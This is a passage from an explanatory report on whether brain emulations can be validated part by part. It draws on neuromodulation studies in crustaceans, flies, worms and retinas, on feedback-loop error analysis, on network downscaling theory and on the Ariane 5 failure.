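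More-Potdar and Golowasch (2023), in *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness after prolonged removal*, report that timing within the cycle recovers almost completely within a day and frequency partly. They also warmed and cooled the ganglion between 9 and 30 °C and found that its timing became less stable after the loss of modulators, then began to steady again by 24 hours. In that experiment, the average frequencies at 12 °C, in cycles per second, were:

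| Hours after the start | Modulatory inputs intact | Modulatory inputs cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The gap between the two groups narrowed mainly because the intact preparations deteriorated. The rise from 0.36 to 0.48 was not statistically significant, so the frequencies at this temperature are weak evidence of recovery. The evidence that timing recovered is stronger. Hamood and colleagues note that the species and the condition of wild-caught animals vary between studies, which may explain some of the disagreement.

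The lobster results create a problem for validation even if crab ganglia never recover. A model fitted to the recovered ganglion could accurately reproduce its behavior in isolation while copying synapses and channels that differ from those in the animal. Checking the rhythm alone would not reveal this, since models of this ganglion with very different parameters can produce similar rhythms. A tester would also have to record the time since isolation and measure the channels and synapses.

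A tester can avoid much of the problem by leaving the modulatory ganglia attached. The nine intact preparations that Hamood and colleagues followed for six days kept roughly their original frequency, even though they were also in a dish. The others slowed because they had lost one nerve, which connects the circuit to those ganglia.

### Fly motion vision at rest and in flight

A fruit fly's vertical system cells are large neurons that respond to vertical movement across a wide part of the visual field, such as the fly sees when its body rotates. Suver (2014), in *Octopamine neurons mediate flight-induced modulation of visual processing in Drosophila melanogaster*, recorded from inside these cells in tethered flies while a striped pattern moved past them. In 19 flies, flight raised the response by 20 to 30 percent when two to eight stripes passed each second. This broadened the cells' tuning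 towards higher speeds, though they still responded most strongly to one stripe per second. Flight also raised their baseline voltage by about 3.4 millivolts.

To find the cause, Suver added octopamine, a modulator related to noradrenaline, to the fluid around the brains of resting flies, and it produced both effects. Octopamine neurons in the visual system became more active as the flies took off, and artificially activating such neurons strengthened the response to motion in resting flies. When she silenced the octopamine neurons, flight no longer strengthened the response but still raised the baseline voltage as usual, so something other than these neurons can raise the voltage.

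Adding modulators to isolated tissue can mislead us about what they do in the animal. Octopamine in the bath raised the baseline voltage, but the flying animal doesn't need octopamine neurons for that effect. A model could reproduce the bath result exactly and still have the wrong cause for the voltage rise in flight. The realistic dose is also uncertain. Suver used 100 micromolar, the lowest concentration that reliably affected the cells, whereas the blood of flying locusts and crickets contains about 0.2 micromolar. The concentration next to a neuron may be very different from that in the blood, and Suver knew of no measurements from inside the fly's brain.

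Octopamine also acts on earlier stages of motion vision. Tuthill et al. (2014) found that certain neurons in the lamina, the first stage after the eye, change their gain and frequency tuning during flight, and that octopamine mimics these changes. In the pathway that detects moving bright edges, the animal's behavioural state alters the speed tuning of T4 cells, the first cells there to distinguish directions of motion, and of four types of neuron that provide their input. The change is especially large in one inhibitory type, which octopamine neurons make more excitable. Walking flies need their octopamine neurons for sustained responses to fast-moving patterns, but not to slow ones. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* describes a similar shift to higher frequencies in T5 cells, which respond to dark edges, when a drug that acts like octopamine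 is present.

The vertical system cells receive their input from T4 and T5 cells, so a modeller who isolates the vertical system cells has to decide which state of the fly that input should represent. If the input comes from resting flies, the model will lack the changes that flight causes upstream. The modeller could compensate by adjusting the vertical system cells until their responses match those in flight, but the model would then produce the right output by changing the wrong cells. Similarly, a model of fly vision built from a connectome will have only one speed tuning if each synapse has one fixed strength, although the fly has at least two.

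### Signals outside the worm's synapses

In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder used small invertebrate circuits with known wiring to argue that a connectome does not fully determine a circuit's function. Predicting function also requires knowing each neuron's electrical behaviour and the modulators acting on it. Many circuits contain parallel pathways, so a signal's route can change with the animal's state.

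*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test of what wiring can predict. The researchers used light to activate single neurons, one every 30 seconds, while recording activity throughout the worm's head. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second, either directly or through other cells.

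They compared these responses with a model that took synaptic strengths from the connectome and excitatory and inhibitory signs from gene expression. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more strongly. Over all pairs, though, R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning the model was less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

Some of the error came from not knowing the strengths and signs of the known synapses. When Randi and colleagues fitted these to their measurements, without allowing any new connections, agreement improved but remained poor. They then looked for signals that bypass synapses, using 18 worms with a mutation that impairs the release of neuropeptides and of monoamines such as dopamine. Signals in these worms followed the wiring somewhat more closely, which suggests that some of the mismatch in normal worms comes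 from chemicals diffusing between neurons.

A neuron called RID is the clearest example. Activating it caused strong responses in three types of neuron to which it has no direct connection, and these responses were weak or absent in the mutants. The shortest routes through the wiring take two or three steps and rely on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. Across the whole head, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms and reliably did not in mutants. They regard this as a minimum, because their criteria excluded pairs that also communicate through synapses.

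These signals travelled about as fast as the others, so the peptides seem to work partly like ordinary transmitters, as well as having slower effects on excitability. A modeller could add such signals as extra connections. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of where they might run, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have a matching receptor. Diffusion may matter less in a mammal's brain, where the distances are greater.

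The poor fit doesn't measure how much neuromodulators matter, because the model relied on assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons that may be wrong. The worms were also immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them sluggish even when free, with an average speed of 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the model, since many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse showed no functional connection. Randi and colleagues also found that a given pair's response often varied from trial to trial, and they suspect that modulators and the worm's recent history are among the reasons.

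*Connectomes*, a review from September 2026, instead emphasizes wiring. It compares a brain to a microprocessor and argues that nobody could reverse-engineer such a device without a detailed wiring diagram. Bargmann and Marder could agree, since a wiring diagram can be necessary without being sufficient.

Their argument counts against early integration as much as against testing by parts. Joining component models built from wiring alone doesn't supply the missing modulators. The joined model would still need cells that release them at the right times and receptors with the right effects.

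### Counting the combinations

A defender of component tests can reply that modulators are chemicals, so an experimenter can add them to isolated tissue and a modeller can add them to the equations. This works at least in part for the stomatogastric ganglion. More-Potdar and Golowasch cite earlier experiments in which adding modulators stabilised the ganglion's rhythm and restored its resistance to temperature changes. If that holds more widely, the difficulty is the number of conditions to test rather than isolation.

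Suppose ten modulators affect a circuit and each can be absent, moderate or high. The number of combinations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049

Testing them all for half an hour each would take more than three years of continuous recording. This estimate leaves out the different inputs the circuit might receive in each condition, the order in which the modulators arrive, and the slow changes they cause over hours or days.

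Several facts about a circuit could make the number of combinations much smaller. If it has receptors for only four of the ten chemicals, 81 combinations remain at three levels each. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* lists 16 receptors for four monoamines, but an experimenter who varies only the four chemicals still has 81 conditions. The additional receptors make more work for the modeller, because each may have a different effect.

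The greatest saving would come if the modulators acted independently. The tester would need one baseline condition and two further levels for each modulator, making 21 in all. If modulators also interacted in pairs, but never in larger groups, the number would rise to 201:

1 + (10 × 2) + (45 × 4) = 201

Experiments have to check the assumption of independence. In Suver's fly experiments, flight did not further strengthen the response to motion once octopamine was in the bath, and effects with a ceiling like this do not simply add up.

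Modulators also rise and fall together as an animal sleeps, walks or feeds, so many of the 59,049 combinations may never occur in a living animal. A tester could focus on the ones that do, but would first have to measure them in the intact animal. Without those measurements, a laboratory could test thousands of mixtures and miss the one present during sleep.

A tester could also draw 300 combinations at random. If the model passes in all of them, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that it would fail in fewer than 1 percent of all combinations. That still allows almost 600 failures, some of which might be in combinations that the animal experiences every day. Drawing the sample from states recorded in living animals would be safer.

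Even a complete set of tests would be open-loop, because the experimenter would set each modulator's level. In a flying fly, the loop may be closed. Suver found that a puff of air briefly strengthened the fly's response to motion, and suggested that the effect of flight starts with mechanical sensations that reach the visual system through octopamine neurons. If so, the sensations of flight alter the fly's vision, which in turn influences how it flies. A test in a dish can show that a model responds correctly at each level of octopamine, but whether a complete emulation would reach the right level at the right moment depends on the cells that release octopamine and the signals that drive them.

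### Neuromodulation in current models

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues describe neuromodulation as still largely missing from brain models. Part of the reason is a lack of data. They consider neuromodulators and neuropeptides even harder to track at scale than electrical activity, and describe the coverage so far as sparse. Most connectomes also lack the molecular labels needed to identify a neuron's receptors.

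Measurements like those of Randi and colleagues let a modeller include some of these effects without representing the chemicals. Their simulation, built directly from the recorded responses, was better than their connectome-based model at predicting which neurons are active together in an undisturbed worm. The recordings include signals carried by peptides, so the simulation does too. But it has no separate variable for a peptide's level, so nobody can raise that level and see what changes.

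*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) compares its worm model with the same atlas. The model covers a core set of neurons involved in moving forwards and backwards. The modellers stimulated these neurons one at a time, with no other input, and compared the simulated responses with the recorded ones. Before each stimulus, the simulated neurons settled into a single resting state, with the forward neurons more active than the reversal neurons. The comparison therefore tests how signals spread from that one state, while a living worm's neuromodulators would move the same neurons through many states.

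## If every part passes its own test, will the whole behave correctly?

If every part of a brain emulation were exactly right and correctly connected to the others, the whole would be right too. Suppose each model part starts in the same state as its biological counterpart and receives the same inputs. Each part then produces the correct output and moves to the correct next state. Those outputs are the inputs of other parts, so at the next moment every part again has the correct state and inputs. This repeats for as long as the model runs, in a closed loop as well as an open one.

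No real test can establish that a model is exactly right under all conditions. Parts that pass imperfect tests can still make a whole that passes, provided that

- the interfaces are correct, so everything that travels between the real parts also travels between the models, with the right timing and strength
- coverage is full, so the tests sampled every condition that the parts meet in the whole
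- the small errors that remain do not grow when modellers join the parts.

A model made of perfect neurons can still fail if it gets the interactions between them wrong. For example, if a modeller connects perfect worm neurons using only the synapses in the connectome, the neuropeptide signals from the neuron RID never reach their targets.

In a system with many parts, the tests of each part have to cover nearly all the conditions it will encounter. Suppose an emulation has 100 parts, and each is within its tested range 99 percent of the time. If the parts leave their ranges independently, all 100 are within range together only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 parts, the figure is about 0.004 percent. Real brain regions don't change independently, since falling asleep alters conditions almost everywhere at once. These shared changes would raise the share of time when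 every part is within range, but many parts would also leave their ranges together. An error in one part of the model can also push neighbouring parts into conditions that never occur in the real brain, which tests based on the real brain would not include.

Whether errors grow depends on how the parts interact. Suppose each time step adds a new error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing error *e* by at most *L*:

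e(t+1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε

If *L* is less than 1, an error that starts at zero never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If each step adds a 1 percent error, the total stays below 2 percent when *L* is 0.5, but it can approach 100 percent when *L* is 0.99. If *L* is greater than 1, the error can grow exponentially until something else limits it.

Brains probably cannot meet this requirement for individual spikes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes affect behaviour. Statistics such as firing rates may still stay close.

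### The same error in two feedback loops

Consider a part that multiplies its input by a gain *A*. Tested alone with an input *u*, it produces an output of *Au*. In the brain, its output *y* also travels through other regions, which multiply it by *B* and send it back to be added to the input:

y = A(u + By)

y = u · A/(1 − AB)

The factor A/(1 − AB) is the closed-loop gain. A positive *B* means that the rest of the brain reinforces the part's output, and a negative *B* means that it opposes it. Here is what happens in each case when the modeller makes *A* 5 percent too high:

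| | Positive feedback | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gain of the part alone, *A* | 0.90 | 9 |
| Feedback through the rest of the brain, *B* | 1 | −1 |
| Correct closed-loop gain | 9 | 0.90 |
| Closed-loop gain with *A* 5% too high | 17.2 | 0.904 |
| Error in the whole | 91% | about 0.5% |
| Largest excess in *A* that keeps the whole within 5% | about 0.5% | about 91% |

Testing a part in isolation sets *B* to zero, so the test finds the same 5 percent error in both parts. That error nearly doubles the response of the whole in one loop but hardly changes it in the other. A tester therefore needs to know something about the loop a part belongs to before deciding how accurate the part must be. An experimenter might estimate the loop's strength without a complete emulation by disturbing the loop in a living animal, as Guo and colleagues did when they silenced the thalamus.

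Short-term memory could require a loop with very little room for error. In the simplest linear version, activity fades with a time constant of *τ*/(1 − *AB*), where *τ* is the time constant of the part alone. If *τ* is 20 milliseconds, *AB* must be 0.98 for the activity to last about a second. If *A* is 1 percent too high, the activity lasts about two seconds, and if *A* is 3 percent too high, the activity grows instead of fading. Real memory circuits may have nonlinear mechanisms that hold activity steady with less precise tuning, but a modeller would have to know whether the circuit has one before relaxing the tolerance.

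Negative feedback is not always safe either, because strong negative feedback with a delay can make a system oscillate. In *Scalability of asynchronous networks is limited by one-to-one mapping*, van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2014) enlarged a simulated network of inhibitory neurons from 10,000 to 50,000 neurons, which gave each neuron five times as many synapses from within the network. Following an established scaling rule, they weakened each synapse by a factor of the square root of five. The total feedback still rose by a factor of about 2.2, and the network began to oscillate. When they weakened each synapse fivefold instead, the feedback stayed the same and the network did not oscillate.

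In both cases they adjusted the outside input so that each neuron received total input with the same mean and variance as before, and they left the models of the individual neurons unchanged. A tester who checked only the neurons and the average size of their inputs would have found nothing wrong.

### Why a smaller network has different correlations

The feedback calculation has a direct parallel in the theory of neural networks. Take a single population of *N* simple neurons that are either on or off. In the analysis by van Albada and colleagues, the average covariance between two of them at the same moment, a measure of how much they vary together, is

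c = (a/N) · W/(1 − W)

Here *a* is the variance of one neuron's activity, and *W* is the effective connectivity, or how strongly a fluctuation in the population's activity feeds back onto the population. If *W* is 0.90, the factor W/(1 − W) is 9. An error that makes *W* 5 percent too high raises the factor to 17.2, as in the positive loop above. The same error makes the correlations last almost twice as long.

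Van Albada and colleagues count a model as downscaled if it replaces some of the brain's recurrent connections with outside input. This includes any component model that simulates an isolated patch of cortex and feeds it noise in place of its missing neighbours. They asked how far one can reduce the number of synapses per neuron while preserving two basic statistics, the average activity and the average correlation between pairs of neurons.

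The obvious approach is to make each remaining synapse stronger. With half as many synapses, each twice as strong, the mean input from the network stays the same. But the variance of that input depends on the square of the synaptic strength, so it doubles. To keep the neurons working in the same way, the modeller has to take an equal amount of variance away from the outside input. Once the outside input has no variance left, the modeller cannot go any further. The smallest fraction of synapses that the network can keep is therefore

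internal variance / (internal variance + external variance)

This limit was 73 percent of the original synapses in an example network with two populations, and about 90 percent in a more detailed model of a cortical microcircuit. Except in some special cases with unusual symmetries, a network with no variable outside input cannot lose any synapses without changing its average activity, its correlations or both.

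Downscaling a network can usually preserve its average activity, so a component model could pass a test of firing rates while its neurons vary together in the wrong way. Van Albada and colleagues recommend checking results from a reduced network against one near its natural size, but they do not conclude that small models are useless or that there is a general minimum size. They assume in their mathematics that activity is steady and irregular and that outside inputs are independent across populations, so inputs with realistic correlations might give better results.

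The same theory also gives a reason to test tissue in isolation. Apart from the special cases, a given pattern of correlations over time is compatible with only one effective connectivity, so correlations are a demanding test of whether a model has the right interactions. In a living brain, shared input from unrecorded neurons can confound this inference. Van Albada and colleagues consider networks with controlled input, such as brain slices, among the most promising places to try it.

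### A proven unit on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The cause was an inertial reference system, a unit that measures orientation and movement, of a type that had worked on Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two of these systems, with almost the same design and software as Ariane 4's.

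The software included a function that aligned the sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but a requirement inherited from Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

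The failure came from a gap in test coverage. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against environmental stresses such as temperature and vibration, even beyond what engineers expected for Ariane 5. But the unit's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory, so nobody tested the unit with it, and the environmental tests could not make up for that omission.

The tests of the complete control system also missed the fault. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, but with software in place of the two inertial units. They connected the real units only in open-loop tests, which the Inquiry Board understood to be checks of the electrical connections and basic communication. The project had planned to include the real units in the closed loop but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the units would already be qualified on their own and partly because the test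 equipment could not produce precise enough signals. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated critical equipment.

The Ariane failure partly supports early integration, but the Inquiry Board also concluded that a test of the unit alone would have exposed the fault. Engineers could have placed it on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals based on the predicted flight. After the accident, the unit's software reproduced the failure on a computer supplied with the actual trajectory. Exposing the fault required the right inputs, but not the rest of the rocket. Ariane's engineers could have derived those inputs from the predicted trajectory, but someone testing a patch of cortex may have no equivalent record of the signals that reach it in the living brain.

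The backup unit offered no protection because it ran identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. A brain emulation could have a similar weakness. Modellers would probably use one description for all neurons of a given type, so a mistake in it would affect every copy in the same direction instead of averaging out. Linssen and Koene give the example of a simulation that divides time into steps that are too long, which can make neurons in the network start to spike together when they should not. The effect gradually disappears as the steps become shorter.

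Models do not always fail outside the tested range, however. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, trained a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex using only responses to briefly shown moving stripes. The networks also generalised to new contrasts and to natural scenes. A model that contains enough of the right mechanism can be correct in conditions it wasn't trained on. The modellers learned this by testing it in those conditions, though, and success with natural scenes doesn't show how the model would behave during sleep.

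### Testing in levels

Engineers commonly validate complex systems from the bottom up, starting with single units, then subsystems, then the complete machine. For Ariane 5's flight control system, this process had four levels: qualifying the equipment, qualifying the main computer's software, integrating the rocket's stages, and validating the whole system. The Inquiry Board describes the principle as checking at each level what engineers could not check at the level below. For a brain, the levels might be the neuron, the local circuit, the region and the whole.

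Passing a test at one level supports only a limited conclusion about the next, which is that the part will respond correctly if its inputs stay within the tested range and the connections work. Testing the parts also makes faults easier to find. When a circuit built from well-tested neurons behaves incorrectly, the modeller has reason to look first at the synapses, the modulators or the inputs.

A modeller may also need to repeat lower-level tests after testing at a higher level. Suppose a neuron model has passed its tests at firing rates of up to 50 spikes per second, but when the modeller uses it in a model of a brain region, some neurons reach 120. The region model may be wrong, or real neurons may reach that rate there and the original tests were too narrow. Either way, the modeller needs to test the neuron model at higher rates before relying on the region model's results.

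The Inquiry Board allowed engineers to replace real equipment with a simulator in tests of a larger system, but only after they had checked carefully that earlier tests covered everything the simulator left out. It also judged that a complete system test with some loss of accuracy was better than an accurate test without the inertial units. The same reasoning supports joining some rough models of brain parts early, to learn which conditions each part meets, while continuing to test the parts individually.

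The comparison with engineering has limits. Engineers choose how the parts of a rocket communicate and can keep the number of connections small. They also specify what each part should do, even if incompletely. Neuroscientists have no such specification for a cortical circuit and have to discover its interfaces, including chemical ones that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

### A correct rhythm from many different circuits

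Tests of the parts may not guarantee a correct whole, but a study of the crustacean pyloric rhythm suggests that testing only the assembled model could leave many errors undetected.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built simplified pyloric circuits from three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron, all consistent with recordings of real neurons that had lost their synaptic inputs, so each version had passed a kind of test in isolation. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. They simulated every combination:

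5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits

In about 20 percent of these circuits, the neurons fired in the correct order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, fell within the normal range on all 15.

Plausible neurons were not enough to guarantee a normal rhythm. Circuits with the same synapses produced very different patterns when they contained different versions of the neurons, although all 150 combinations of neurons could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses. These results are consistent with the argument that correct parts make a correct whole, because nobody had validated the synapses or shown that a particular set of neurons belonged together.

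The result is more troubling for someone who tests only the whole. Two of the circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms, although the neuronal and synaptic conductances the researchers compared differed at least threefold. Even among 633 circuits that stayed within 10 percent of a chosen circuit on all 15 features, most synapses varied over the full range of strengths. The main exception was the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, which had to be weak, as it is in the animal.

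Neuroscientists call this parameter degeneracy, meaning that many different sets of parameters give similar behaviour. It also occurs in models of the mammalian brain.

*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* gives an example from the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that may make similar inputs more distinct, a process called pattern separation. The 47 networks that met the modellers' criteria had widely varying synaptic strengths. Four of them had similar granule cell activity and separated patterns about equally well, but in one of the four, an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

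In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can show how much the circuits of real animals vary. Their objection matters less for validation, because even if all lobsters had identical circuits, hundreds of thousands of incorrect models would still pass the test of 15 features.

Parameters matter even when a circuit's behaviour is right, because circuits that behave alike in one condition may differ in another. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to work under several neuromodulators could rule out many of the alternative parameter sets. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examines 100 models of the pyloric circuit that have different parameters but similar output. The rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons' own channels, so a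 modeller of this circuit has reason to set stricter tolerances for the neurons than for the synapses.

Disturbing a circuit can also expose errors that don't show up in its normal activity. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares networks by how well they predict the effects of switching cells on or off with light. Predictions were worst when the modellers removed either of two biological rules: that each neuron is purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, and that inhibitory neurons connect only locally. The modellers suspect that such features are hard to infer from undisturbed activity alone.

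### How far wiring and partial recordings constrain a model

A connectome reduces the number of models that fit, because modellers no longer have to guess which neurons connect. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this helps when recordings cover only some of the neurons. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", in place of a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but unknown neuron properties, such as gains. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the teacher's other neurons.

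Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the activity of the rest well above chance. The number needed depended on the activity's dimensionality (roughly, how many independent patterns it combines), not on the size of the network. If 10,000 neurons mostly rise and fall together in five patterns, a modest sample may reveal most of their activity. The predictions failed without the wiring. Two of the teacher networks used fruit fly connectomes, one from a larval movement circuit and the other from the adult head-direction system.

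This is encouraging for anyone who wants to validate a large model without recording every cell. But the teacher was a model too, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes from using the wrong kind of model neuron for a real brain. A result can also be well above chance and still be inaccurate. A brain that moves between sleep, feeding and flight probably produces more independent patterns than one performing a single task, so the modeller may need recordings from more neurons and more states.

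Knowing what a circuit does can provide some of the information that recordings don't. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined the wiring of the fly's motion pathways with training on a motion-detection task. The model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 studies. But nobody can say precisely what task to train a model of a patch of association cortex on.

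### Sleep and waking as tests of the whole

Some properties exist only when many parts work together. Sleep, for example, involves coordinated changes in the cortex, the thalamus and the cells that release neuromodulators, along with a change in how the animal responds to the world. Researchers call these patterns emergent whole-brain dynamics, and a tester can compare them only when the parts are running together.

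Parts can still show some features of these states. For instance, a model of the isolated cat gyrus could pass a test for slow waves. That test could not show whether the waves would begin when the animal falls asleep, coordinate with spindles from the thalamus, or give way to waking activity at the right moment.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that modellers do not have to add emergent properties separately. Their example is coherent oscillation, in which neurons fire in a shared rhythm. If these oscillations arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct and complete simulation of those properties will also produce the oscillations.

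Exact parts, correctly joined, do seem to make an exact whole. But this argument assumes that the low-level model is correct and complete, which is what validation is supposed to check. Even if sleep arises entirely from the parts and their interactions, it may be the first test that reveals a missing modulator or a loop with the wrong gain.

When a joined model fails such a test, the result does not identify the faulty part. A model that never leaves slow-wave sleep might lack a modulator, have the wrong synaptic strengths or contain a numerical error. Testing the components first would narrow the search. This is one of the main practical reasons to test them, even if those tests cannot establish whether the whole is right.

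A model's success can be weak evidence of its accuracy too. Even isolated tissue can produce slow waves, so a model doesn't need to be very accurate to produce them. Many incorrect models could also produce them, because different combinations of parameters can give the same behavior (parameter degeneracy).

A more demanding test would use changes of state. Modellers could fit the model to data from waking animals, then set its neuromodulators to the levels measured during sleep. Without further adjustment, the model should develop slow waves, spindles and weaker responses to outside events, and it should return to waking activity when the neuromodulators return to waking levels. In a harder version, the model's own cells would have to release the neuromodulators at the right times. Most current connectome simulations could not run this test, because they represent the wiring in a single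 state, as *Connectomes* points out.

Many emergent properties need much less than a whole brain. A neuron's spikes emerge from its channels, and the pyloric rhythm emerges from a few dozen cells at most. Modellers could therefore run Sandberg and Bostrom's proposed small-scale tests of detail at most levels between a synapse and a brain region without creating anything that sleeps or wakes. They could not test the alternation between sleep and waking until they joined enough of the brain to produce it.

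## Which parts have been validated on their own?

Modellers have come closest to validating a part in isolation when an experimenter can control its main input. The retina is the clearest case. This sheet of neurons at the back of the eye turns light into electrical signals, and its output cells, the ganglion cells, send spikes to the brain through the optic nerve. An experimenter can take a retina out of the eye, keep it alive in a dish and project a film onto it. The light-sensitive cells come out with it, so it still receives the kind of input it had in the animal. *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain* (2020) describes isolated salamander retinas as robust and long-lived, with intact responses to light.

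### Predicting the output of a retina

In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) recorded from the ganglion cells of tiger salamanders while showing the retinas films of natural images, jittered to imitate eye movements, and of white noise, a flickering pattern of random squares. They then trained a three-layer artificial neural network to predict each cell's firing from the previous 400 milliseconds of film. On film held back from training, its predictions were nearly as accurate as possible, given that a ganglion cell responds slightly differently each time the same film is shown. The standard simpler model, which applies one filter to the image and one curve to the result, was much less accurate.

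The network predicted new responses better with 25 minutes of training recordings than the simpler model did with 60, even though its larger number of adjustable parameters (about 150,000 versus about 4,000) could have made it more likely to overfit. It was also more accurate when McIntosh and colleagues trained both models on white noise alone and tested them on natural scenes, so it had evidently learned something about the retina that holds for more than one kind of film.

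A model can score well and still lack a mechanism that the real retina has. A real retina adapts to changes in brightness and contrast over seconds or tens of seconds, but a network that uses only the last 400 milliseconds of input cannot. When McIntosh and colleagues added a layer with a memory of ten seconds, the network began to adapt to sudden changes in contrast, but its score on natural scenes stayed about the same. The score on those scenes therefore could not be used to tell whether a model adapts, and a tester would need to include sudden changes in contrast as well.

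An emulation also has to reproduce the retina's inner workings, and the evidence for that is thinner. *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the internal units of a similar network can be interpreted as the actions of real interneurons, the cells between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) reports that networks trained only on natural scenes also reproduce several known responses to artificial stimuli, including the omitted stimulus response, in which ganglion cells fire when a regular series of flashes stops. But the same paper points out that a model can predict most of a cell's activity without explaining it, so the modeller may have replaced one black box with another.

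Work on marmoset monkeys shows that models with different mechanisms can predict a cell's responses equally well. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) tested a model that uses only the average brightness and contrast of the area a ganglion cell responds to. A more detailed model divides that area into subunits, which may correspond to the cells that feed the ganglion cell, but it predicted responses to films no better than the simple one. Either model could be used to predict the retina's output, but someone building an emulation would have to check the subunits another way, such as by recording from the interneurons.

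### The retina of an awake mouse

A retina in a dish is cut off from the brain, which matters more than neuroscientists once assumed. In *Arousal Modulates Retinal Output* (2020), Schröder, Steinmetz and colleagues recorded from the endings of retinal axons in the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, while mice stood or ran on a treadmill. In complete darkness, the activity of 45 percent of the endings was correlated with running speed. About half of these became more active as the mouse ran faster, and the rest became less active.

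Arousal also changed the response to moving stripes. When the pupil was wide, a sign of arousal, 26 percent of the endings responded less, by an average of 28 percent, while 5 percent responded more. Their selectivity for the direction of movement fell by 17 percent, although most kept the same preferred direction. The extra light that enters a wide pupil cannot explain the effects of running in darkness.

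These changes might have arisen in the colliculus, where other neurons can act on the axon endings. Schröder and colleagues therefore recorded from the axons in the optic tract, before they reach the colliculus. Only 25 axons passed strict checks, and the firing of nine of them was correlated with running speed in darkness. So arousal changes the firing of at least some ganglion cells, though the sample is too small to tell how many.

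Adding the missing chemicals to a dish may not reproduce their effects in an awake animal. In mice, neurons in the hypothalamus send histamine to the retina, and Gonschorek and Euler (2025), in *When the brain talks back to the eye*, compare two experiments on its effects. In isolated retinas and anaesthetised mice, histamine made the responses of some direction-selective cells faster and more sharply tuned. In awake mice, raising histamine made visual responses slower and weaker across cell types. Gonschorek and Euler conclude that findings about neuromodulation from isolated retinas should be treated carefully. A model could match histamine's effect in a dish but get the direction of its effect wrong in an awake mouse.

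The broad types of retinal response seem to persist when the retina is removed from the animal. Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026), in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, compared about 200,000 axon endings in awake mice with more than 26,000 ganglion cells from isolated retinas. The responses initially looked very different, partly because the experiments used different fluorescent dyes and proteins to measure activity. Qiu and colleagues trained an algorithm to remove the differences between the datasets while preserving the shape of each response. Every group of ganglion cells then closely resembled at least one type of response in the awake mice, though the types did not match one to one.

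That comparison cannot show that the responses are equal in strength or speed. An algorithm trained to make responses from different datasets indistinguishable may remove real effects of being awake along with the effects of the dyes. Together, these experiments suggest that a good model of the isolated retina would be roughly right in the animal but need corrections for arousal, which experimenters can measure only in awake animals.

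### A swimming rhythm without a swimming animal

The lamprey, a jawless, eel-like fish, swims by bending its body in waves that travel from head to tail. Physiologists can remove its spinal cord, place it in a dish and add a chemical that excites its neurons in place of the brain's usual signal to swim. The cord then produces bursts of activity that alternate between left and right and travel along its length, much as they would in a swimming lamprey.

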